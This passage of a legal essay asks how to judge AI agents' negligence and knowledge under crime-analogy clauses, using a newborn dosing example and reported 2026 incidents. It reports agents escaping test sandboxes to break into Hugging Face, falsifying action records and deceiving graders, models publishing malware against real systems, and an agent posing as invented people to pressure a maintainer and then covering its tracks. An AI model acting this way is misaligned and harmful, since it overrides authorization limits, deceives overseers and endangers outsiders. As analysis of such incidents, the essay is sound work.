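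Ramakrishnan has a different worry, that the comparison may become circular. Suppose nearly all competent doctors come to rely on the same model to diagnose a disease. The model's error rate is then also the doctors' error rate, so the model can never fall below the professional standard. Asking what a careful doctor would conclude without the model avoids this problem for a while. But if no doctor has diagnosed the disease unaided for twenty years, there may be nobody who can answer that question.

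#### Comparing the agent with other AI systems

Chagal-Feferkorn, a legal scholar, proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard in *How Can I Tell If My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021). Chagal-Feferkorn's earlier work models the standard on the "reasonable person" and "reasonable professional" of existing law, and the 2021 article adjusts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. In the dosing case, an adjustment could make the standard stricter or more lenient. Boredom would never excuse an algorithm, because algorithms do not get bored, but an algorithm might not be to blame for missing something that could only be seen by looking into the cot.

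The standard needs a group of comparable systems. Diamantis points out that many fields have too few of them to form a baseline. Ramakrishnan finds no principled way to choose the group even if there were plenty. It could contain agents with the same architecture, the same computing power or the same job, and one could count either the bare model or the model together with the software around it. There is also a problem if every dosing agent on the market would have misread the grams. In that case none would have been less careful than the others, and the harm to 120 babies would not have involved any departure from the standard.

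Diamantis's own solution is to treat an AI as negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all people and machines doing the same thing. Suppose clinicians write 20 million orders a year with 50 harmful errors per 100,000, and agents write 5 million with 10 per 100,000. Together they make 10,500 errors in 25 million orders, or 42 per 100,000. If agents later write 20 million orders and clinicians 5 million, at the same error rates, the total falls to 4,500, or 18 per 100,000. Another agent that makes 30 errors per 100,000 in both years would pass in the first and fail in the second. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the standard becomes stricter as the technology improves.

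A stricter version would compare every agent with the best one available. Abbott comes close to this in a later book that Ramakrishnan quotes, arguing that once AI is safer than people and practical to substitute for them, it "should set the baseline", even for humans. American judges have sometimes required new technology before it was customary. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeal court blamed the owners of two tugboats for not carrying working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tug owners did not supply them.

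A tug owner knew what a radio did, but *From Optional to Obligatory* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) argues that a person deciding whether to use or follow an AI device may not know enough for refusal to be unreasonable, so English tort law does not oblige them to do so merely because the device is more accurate in tests. The best-system standard is even harder to defend in criminal law. If the leading agent makes 8 errors per 100,000 and its nearest rival makes 9, the difference is too small to show carelessness, let alone gross negligence.

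#### The developer's own care

Ramakrishnan thinks it is a mistake to try to define a careful model, and that courts should instead ask whether the developer took reasonable care. In his example, a user persuades a model that she wants to defend people against a chemical weapon, and it gives her instructions for making one. The model may have been as careful as a reasonable person who heard the same story, but the developer could still have been negligent, for instance if the developer did not monitor conversations for signs of this trick.

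Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* starts from the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The cost of preventing every error in a neural network is hard to state because nobody can inspect the network line by line. Htin would therefore treat compliance with a recognized standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as initial evidence of reasonable care. He would also require developers to fix a flaw once it becomes known.

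For the families of the newborns, the developer's care is the right thing to investigate. They would want to know whether anyone had tested the agent with the wrong units, which might have taken an afternoon. But the developer's care doesn't determine whether the agent's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. A developer may test thoroughly and still release an agent that does something outrageous, and an untested agent may happen to behave well.

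| Comparator | Result for the 120 newborns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasonable person | Fell far short, because anyone would know that the weight was impossible |
| Human professional in the same job | Fell far short, because a pharmacist would also know the usual dose |
| Reasonable AI system of the same kind | Depends on whether similar agents would have misread the grams |
| Best system available | Fell short if the best agent would have caught the error |
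| Developer's own care | Depends on how the developer tested and monitored the agent |

The words "if committed by a human" rule out a comparison with other AI systems or with the developer. That leaves the ordinary person and the professional, and the professional is again the better choice. New York's definition refers to the care that a reasonable person would take "in the situation", which here means the situation of someone whose job is to choose doses for newborns. The ordinary person is still useful as a minimum standard, particularly for a general-purpose agent with no obvious human counterpart, because the choice of profession matters less if even someone outside it would have seen the danger.

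### How driving law measures care

Rules for self-driving cars have defined a careful driver in numbers, which suggests that "a careful professional" is a less vague standard than it sounds. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for these cars that aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers".

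Reasonable care is a higher standard than average human performance. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, and 40 of these happen only because a driver was drunk or looking at a phone. If everyone drove carefully, there would be about 60. A self-driving system that caused 80 over the same distance would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. Leaving out errors caused by carelessness could also matter in hospitals, where the clinicians' 50 errors per 100,000 orders may include many by people too rushed to take reasonable care.

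UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, goes further by modelling a competent and careful driver. The model applies to a few situations, such as when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car at 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

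At 60 kilometres per hour, or 16.7 metres per second, the stopping distance works out as follows, if the braking force builds up evenly:

- Recognizing the risk and starting to brake: 1.15 s × 16.7 m/s = 19.2 metres
- Brakes building up to full force: 9.5 metres, by which time the car has slowed to 14.4 m/s
- Full braking: 14.4² ÷ (2 × 7.6) = 13.6 metres

The total is about 42 metres. If the system has 50 metres in which to stop and hits the stationary vehicle, it did worse than a careful driver would have. If it has only 30 metres, a careful driver would have crashed too, so the collision alone is not evidence of carelessness. One could object that a careful driver would not have been so close to the car in front. The reaction model mostly covers what happens after the danger appears, not how the car got into that position.

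The numbers also show how large a departure was. At this speed, reacting a tenth of a second late adds less than 2 metres to the stopping distance, while reacting three seconds late adds 50. British criminal law already distinguishes degrees of departure: a person commits careless driving if their driving falls "below" the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving if it falls "far below" that standard and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. No statute defines "far" in metres, but it is much easier to decide whether a departure was gross when the distance it added is known.

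### One night or the whole record

The British principles concern how safe a type of vehicle is overall, whereas the UN driver model applies to a single encounter on the road. The dosing agent does very well if judged on its overall safety, but terribly if judged on a single case.

Under Diamantis's proposal, the agent was not negligent. Its rate of 10 harmful errors per 100,000 orders is below any combined rate that includes clinicians, whose rate is 50. The argument for this standard is that patients ultimately care about the average. If the hospitals write 20 million orders a year, clinicians would make 10,000 harmful errors and the agent would make 2,000, including those involving newborns. A finding of gross negligence might lead the hospitals to drop the agent, in which case 8,000 more patients a year would be harmed.

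Abbott makes a similar argument about cars. He imagines a human driver who causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer that causes one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer saves 9 of them, but replacing the human with a second computer saves 90. He concludes that the law should encourage such replacements, even if that weakens incentives to perfect the machines.

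Abbott would use a computer's average safety to decide which liability rule applies, but a good average would not excuse a negligent act. A manufacturer that proved its computer was safer than a person would no longer be strictly liable, and the court would then examine the particular act for negligence. Suppose self-driving cars crash less than people do overall but more often into white cars. The owner of a white car would have to prove negligence because the average is good, but she could still win if a careful driver would have avoided hitting her car. If the manufacturer had predicted one death every 200 million miles and the actual rate was one every 50 million, Abbott would make it strictly liable again.

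For a crime-analogy clause, judging each act separately is clearly better, because criminal courts do not excuse a crime on the grounds of past good conduct. A surgeon who kills a patient by operating drunk cannot offer the thousand patients she saved earlier as a defense. The worry about frightening hospitals is also weaker here than in a lawsuit over damages, because usually the only consequence is a report. A report about the grams error might prompt other hospitals to check their own software before it hurts anyone.

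A record of past performance still has limited relevance, because even careful people make errors. A pharmacist who processes 40,000 orders a year will eventually misread a digit, and nobody thinks this makes her a criminal. One could test how much an agent's error differs from ordinary slips by giving the same records to careful professionals who don't know the outcome. The figures in the table are invented.

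| Error | Careful pharmacists who make it | What would have prevented it | Likely judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a drug interaction that only one obscure paper has reported | 170 of 200 | A long literature search | Not negligent |
| Reading a badly printed 1.5 as 15 | 7 of 200 | A call to the ward | Perhaps negligent, but not grossly |
| Dosing a newborn as a patient of 3,400 kg | 0 of 200 | A glance at the date of birth | Grossly negligent |

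However, an error is not gross merely because no human would make it. Suppose an agent reads drug labels through a camera, and a faint pattern of dots, invisible to people, makes it read "morphine" as "saline". None of the 200 pharmacists would make this mistake either, but only because their eyes work differently. The fair comparison is with a nurse whose label really did say "saline" and who had no reason to doubt it. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* suggests that the type of mistake a model makes may matter more than the number. Here, it matters whether the agent could not see the warning signs or had them and did not use them. The dosing agent had the date of birth, the ward name and the drug's usual dose in the same record as the weight.

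The Learned Hand formula gives a rough idea of the size of the departure. Htin uses it for developers and hospitals, but one can also apply it to a single act. Suppose asking a nurse to confirm the baby's weight would have cost $2 of her time. The dose had a 50% chance of causing a $10 million loss, and her answer would certainly have prevented it. The agent saved $2 and exposed the baby to an expected loss of $5 million. Now suppose another agent skips an $80 blood test that would have prevented a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss. The expected loss is $100, so this agent is also negligent under the formula, but only narrowly. No court has set a ratio at which negligence becomes gross, but the expected loss was 2.5 million times the cost of the precaution in the first case and 1.25 times in the second, so only the first seems to be more than an ordinary lapse.

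As with the forty thousand insulin orders, repetition increases the departure from the standard of care only if each order was a separate decision. An agent that calculated each dose separately failed to notice an absurd number 120 times, while one that applied a single rule to all the records made one bad decision.

### Whether a machine can be blameworthy

A developer's lawyer in New York could try to end this inquiry early by arguing that the state's highest court requires serious moral blame for criminal negligence, and that no machine can meet this test because nobody can morally blame a machine.

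*Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, lends this some support. It argues that people can wrong each other by handing over the work of care to instruments that cannot perceive, put things in context or act as a human would, even when handing it over was reasonable, and that the right response is strict liability for the harm. If so, the wrong in the hospitals was leaving newborns in the care of something unable to care for them, and it would be a mistake to blame the agent. Abbott also rejects blame, but for practical reasons. He sees no benefit in punishing a computer and thinks that its victims are entitled to careful conduct whatever it was "thinking".

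Even if both are right about machines, the clause is unaffected, because the blame in the comparison falls on a human. The judges in *Cabrera* looked for carelessness so serious that it would be apparent to "anyone who shares the community's general sense of right and wrong". Under a crime-analogy clause, they would have to imagine what that person would think of a pharmacist who had dosed 120 babies as if they were elephants. Negligence doesn't require deliberation, since a driver can be negligent in going through a red light he never noticed. It therefore doesn't matter that the agent may not have deliberated in any way we can follow, which is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for doubting that models can be negligent.

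The lawyer might reply that the court considered the driver as well as the driving, since it mentioned that Cabrera was young and inexperienced. The lawyer could add that a newly released agent is inexperienced too. But the comparator is a competent professional, and a hospital would not let a trainee set every newborn's dose alone at night. If the developer wants the allowance that people make for learners, it should have given the agent a supervisor.

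A more promising argument for the developer is that its agent merely failed to notice that a number was in grams, much as the driver in *Boutin* failed to see a police car in the fog. If New York requires a person to have created the risk through some further misconduct, then misreading 120 weights may not be enough, however absurd the readings were. Every order the agent sent did create a risk, but Cabrera also created a risk by driving into the bend, and the court did not consider that enough to uphold his conviction.

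New York judges found that further misconduct in drinking, racing and defying warnings. Of these, only ignoring warnings applies to AI agents. Suppose the pump displayed the alarm "exceeds limit for newborn" before each dose, and the agent overrode it all 120 times because it routinely overrode every alarm from that make of pump. Nothing shows that the agent registered what the alarm meant, so this is still negligence and not recklessness. But a pharmacist who did the same would be much more like the driver in *Paul V.S.*, who sped up when his passenger told him to slow down, than the driver in the fog.

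In that version, New York's current law would probably cover the event as third-degree assault. The agent operated the pumps directly, so it is easier to call them its dangerous instruments than in the deleted database case. Without the alarms, the outcome in New York is doubtful. In California, SB 1047 would probably have covered both versions as involuntary manslaughter, while SB 53 covers neither.

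## Applying the steps to incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI agents had broken into outsiders' computer systems or tried to. All three incidents began in tests of hacking ability, in which someone tells an agent to break into a practice target. None caused anything like the harm that a crime-analogy clause requires, but the organizations published an unusual amount about what the agents did and wrote.

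The possible offence in each incident is a computer crime, judged here under California law wherever the events took place. The main question is whether the agent knew it had no permission. That question would not arise under SB 53, which counts cyberattacks without comparing the agent's conduct to a human's. The agents' mental states therefore matter mainly under the open wording, if it covers crimes that require knowledge.

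### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. Some agents got out of the closed test environment, and about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private code and data.

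The best evidence about the agents' state of mind is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an improvised board the agents used to write to each other.

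The evidence of knowledge is direct. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the intrusion was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third called something it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact", which suggests it did not think the breach was simulated. METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and one agent refused to take part because it recognized the activity as malicious.

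An agent can know that it is cheating in a test without knowing that it is trespassing. Some of the agents' efforts to hide their tracks are evidence only of cheating, because the agents were trying to fool the program that they thought would mark their work. Other evidence bears on whether they knew they were trespassing. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a bland, false description, which would have been pointless if it had thought the company agreed to what it was doing.

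The agents could not use the message board to give each other permission to enter Hugging Face's machines. A lawyer for OpenAI might argue otherwise, because METR found that some agents treated the board as an authority, asked it for consent and obeyed its vetoes. Some agents also thought that part of the marking system might run on Hugging Face's machines, but that does not help them either. A student who breaks into an office because he thinks the exam answers are there still knows that he isn't allowed in.

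#### What the agents wanted

Investigators disagree about the agents' purpose. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR thinks most of them wanted to learn how the marking program worked, because many already believed their own task had no solution. METR had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive.

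| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the marking program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive involved the marking program in about 60 of the 100 and solutions or records in about 30. METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate.

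The disagreement does not affect the analysis of unauthorized access. On either account, the agents broke in to get something they wanted, so they directly intended the access as a means to that end. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. This fairly describes what OpenAI wanted, but the agents did not break in by accident while doing something else.

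One episode resembles the fix-the-outcome test. An agent that had organized much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the practice targets. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, which would be expected if the intrusion was only a means. But METR adds that the agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may instead have run out of its computing budget.

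Early accounts were milder. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts that METR published a month later contradict this, since agents wrote at length about deceiving the marking program. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right, but a person can be guilty of unauthorized access without wanting to break anything.

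Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His remark is about the developer, whose state of mind is irrelevant under the clause.

Some evidence also suggests that agents were aware of risk. One agent had a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It decided not to because, in METR's paraphrase, doing so posed "huge ethical risks", but it continued the intrusion. If another agent with the same key had noted the same danger and deleted the machines anyway, that would be good evidence that it was reckless about the damage.

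#### How far the evidence goes

About 700 agents took part, but METR based its finding that they understood what they were doing on an automated search of only 10 to 30 transcripts. It drew these at random from 285 that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. If none of 30 sampled transcripts contains an agent that thought the attack was allowed, about one in ten agents in the set could still have thought so. With 10 transcripts, it could be one in four. This uncertainty matters when judging a particular agent, but it hardly affects a judgment of the intrusion as a whole, because the agents that plainly knew were enough to carry it out.

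GPT-5.6 Sol did most of METR's transcript reading. It was also one of the two models in the intrusion, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worries that its readings are too charitable. Correcting for that would strengthen the evidence of knowledge.

The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contain such falsifications, although all those METR found were small experiments. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than this record, because they showed few signs of trying to alter it and because, as METR notes, OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it.

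The biggest gap is that neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI later built a new test and found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into out-of-scope systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. That result is useful for preventing another intrusion, but we can't infer from it what the agents knew in July.

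### Anthropic's models and the supposed simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. The instructions in all six told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

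The candidate offence is again unauthorized access. For the model that published malicious software, it is knowingly introducing that software into other people's computers, which the same section of California's code covers. Anthropic gives the following account of what each model believed.

| Model | What it did | What it believed about the target | What it did after noticing signs that the target was real |
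|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of data at a company that shared its name with the fictional target | At first simulated, later real in all four runs | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be real, then decided that it was simulated | Continued |
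| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

At the start, all of the models seem to have made an easy mistake of fact. Test designers include realistic details on purpose, so a company that looks real may not be. As long as a model believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, it did not know that it lacked permission. Its conduct is harder to assess once it had reason to doubt this.

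#### Opus 4.7

In two of the four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. If it honestly believed that the company had agreed to take part, it did not know that it lacked permission, even if the belief was careless. Anthropic's account of the other two runs is inconsistent. Anthropic attributes this reasoning to only two runs when it describes the incident, but its later analysis implies that every run that continued did so on the same assumption. If the description is right, the other two runs may have involved knowing intrusion. Anthropic also does not say how much of the data the model had already taken when it recognized the company as real, and only what it did after that point could count as knowing.

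#### Mythos 5

Mythos 5 came close to the right answer early on, when it wrote that if it was on the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was not on the real internet, because it did not recognize the organizations that vouched for the security of its connections and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. When real computers began to install the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

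The model's training data presumably ended before 2026, so the date would have looked wrong to it, even though the date was correct and a person would find the argument absurd. The fairest human comparison is a tester who has just returned from a long stay somewhere without news and has lost track of the year. He might briefly find the date suspicious, but one would expect him to check it.

Anthropic writes that a human participant who went to the lengths Mythos 5 did to publish the package would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. The model needed an account to publish the package, and an email address to open the account. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, without success. It then found an email provider that didn't require a number. Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic calls the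 models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable.

On the functional reading, the model's conclusion that it was in a simulation is strong evidence against knowledge, particularly because its later behaviour fits that conclusion. On the imagined-human reading, the result depends largely on whether the human knows what year it is. He may have been honestly mistaken if he knows only what the model knew, but he almost certainly was not if he is an ordinary security tester in 2026. The earlier rule that the imagined human should not know more than the model supports limiting him to what the model knew, but not strongly enough to settle the matter.

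The model's early doubt would matter more for a crime of recklessness. Suppose that one of the 15 systems had controlled a ventilator and a patient had died. Recklessness would depend on whether Mythos 5 still thought there was a real chance that it was wrong about the simulation, which is not clear from Anthropic's summary. Gross negligence would be easier to establish, because the model had itself identified the danger and dismissed it on such poor grounds.

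#### The research model

The internal research model stopped after it noticed that the system it had entered was in an account unconnected to the exercise and concluded that the target was real. One would want a person in its position to do the same, though sooner. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the model knew the target was real before the break-in. Stopping would not excuse a crime it had already committed, but it is some evidence that the model had genuinely believed the target was not real, since its behavior changed as soon as that belief did.

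Anthropic stresses that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so they cannot prove that newer models behave better. It also says that the models might have behaved differently if the instructions had told them about the internet access. A developer could test this by rerunning each model with a true statement that the internet is live, then again with an added statement that the company has not agreed to anything. If Opus 4.7 stopped only after the second statement, its assumption that the company had consented was probably sincere.

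All of this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model alignment failure. When it published its account, it was discussing an independent review with METR and had promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, from the malicious package incident.

### The agent with false identities

The third incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5, the model from Anthropic's second incident, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

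In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers and staff who maintain the project and posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

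Extortion does not fit the "pressure" in this incident, because AISI describes deception, not threats. Theft by false pretense does not fit either, because the agent sought approval, not property. The best candidate is an attempt to introduce malicious code into other people's computers. In California, the completed offence requires only knowledge, but an attempt requires a specific intent to commit the crime. The maintainer's refusal left only an attempt, so the mental element is harder to prove.

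The agent's purpose in inventing three supporters for a piece of code was fairly clearly to get someone to accept the code. AISI says that the agent acted to complete its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But AISI found the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

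The agent's knowledge is much less clear. AISI "cannot yet be certain" when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), refers to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The words "in practice" leave open what the agent took those people and organisations to be.

The posts edited in the cover-up are good evidence that the agent expected the maintainer to object, but weaker evidence that it thought the maintainer was a real person. A guest playing the killer at a murder-mystery weekend, for example, will hide the rubber knife when he hears footsteps. He wants to avoid discovery and knows the other guests would object to finding the knife, but he doesn't think anyone is dead.

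Two facts make the innocent explanation less convincing than in Anthropic's tests. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, whereas Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. The agent had also researched the lives of particular people before it wrote to them. But the same model had already concluded once, on weak evidence, that the real internet was a simulation, and it could have done so again.

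A developer could argue that the agent thought it had permission because nobody had forbidden what it did. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. A human tester could hardly rely on the lack of such a rule. If a bank hires someone to test its alarms and lends him a car, he doesn't need to be told not to use it to rob a petrol station. AISI's silence could not amount to consent from the maintainer, unless the agent thought that AISI had invented the maintainer too.

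One agent left behind accounts and instructions for using them, and other agents later found and used both. Each of these later agents must be assessed separately. An agent that read "these accounts belong to invented people" and then used them to deceive someone knew that the account holders were not real, but an agent that found only a working password may not have known this.

Rerunning the agent with convincing proof that the maintainer is a volunteer with no part in the test could help show what it believed about him. AISI said its analysis was continuing and that it intended to arrange an independent review by METR.

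### Results under the four readings

The table shows only whether each agent's state of mind would satisfy the clause, assuming that the open wording covers crimes of knowledge. The entries in the objective column count only on the further presumption that the agent knew or intended what a reasonable person would have known or foreseen.

| Agent and candidate offence | Category | Imagined-human | Functional | Objective |
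|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents: unauthorized access | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Opus 4.7, after recognizing a real company: unauthorized access | Counts | Probably does not count in two runs; unclear in the other two | Same as imagined-human | Counts |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test: introducing malicious code | Counts | Doubtful | Probably does not count | Probably counts |
| Internal research model: unauthorized access | Counts | Probably does not count | Does not count | Doubtful |
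| Mythos 5 in AISI's test: attempt to introduce malicious code | Counts | Probably counts | Unclear until AISI knows more about what the agent believed | Counts |

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents wrote down that they had no authority and then acted. A human with the same notes would have known that authority was lacking, as would a reasonable person, so this case doesn't require choosing between readings.

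The category reading does worst on the research model, because it treats a model that stopped when it realized its mistake the same as agents that knew from the beginning.

In the AISI case, the imagined-human and functional readings differ mainly because people would assume that a human tester who writes to a named stranger on a public website knows the stranger exists. That assumption is less safe for an agent that does much of its work among simulated people. A developer could fairly ask that the imagined tester also have spent his career in simulations, which would move the result towards "unclear".

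### Distance from the harm thresholds

None of the incidents came close to the thresholds in SB 53 and the laws modelled on it.

- **Hugging Face:** OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. It describes no injuries and gives no estimate of the financial loss. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits just to investigate, and the damage threshold of $1 billion is 2,500 times that.
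- **Anthropic:** The malicious package was available for about an hour. The most serious effect, in Anthropic's view, was the access to several hundred rows of one company's data.
- **AISI:** The institute found no real-world harm, although it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

If the maintainer had approved the code and hospitals had installed it, the code could have caused sixty deaths. Proving that the agent meant to plant the code would not be enough for murder on the imagined-human reading, because an agent thinking only about its hacking challenge might not have known that the code endangered anyone's life. Under SB 53, the deaths would probably still count because the conduct was a cyberattack. Under the open wording, one could rely on the computer crime, or on manslaughter if the agent had been grossly negligent about what the code might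 do.
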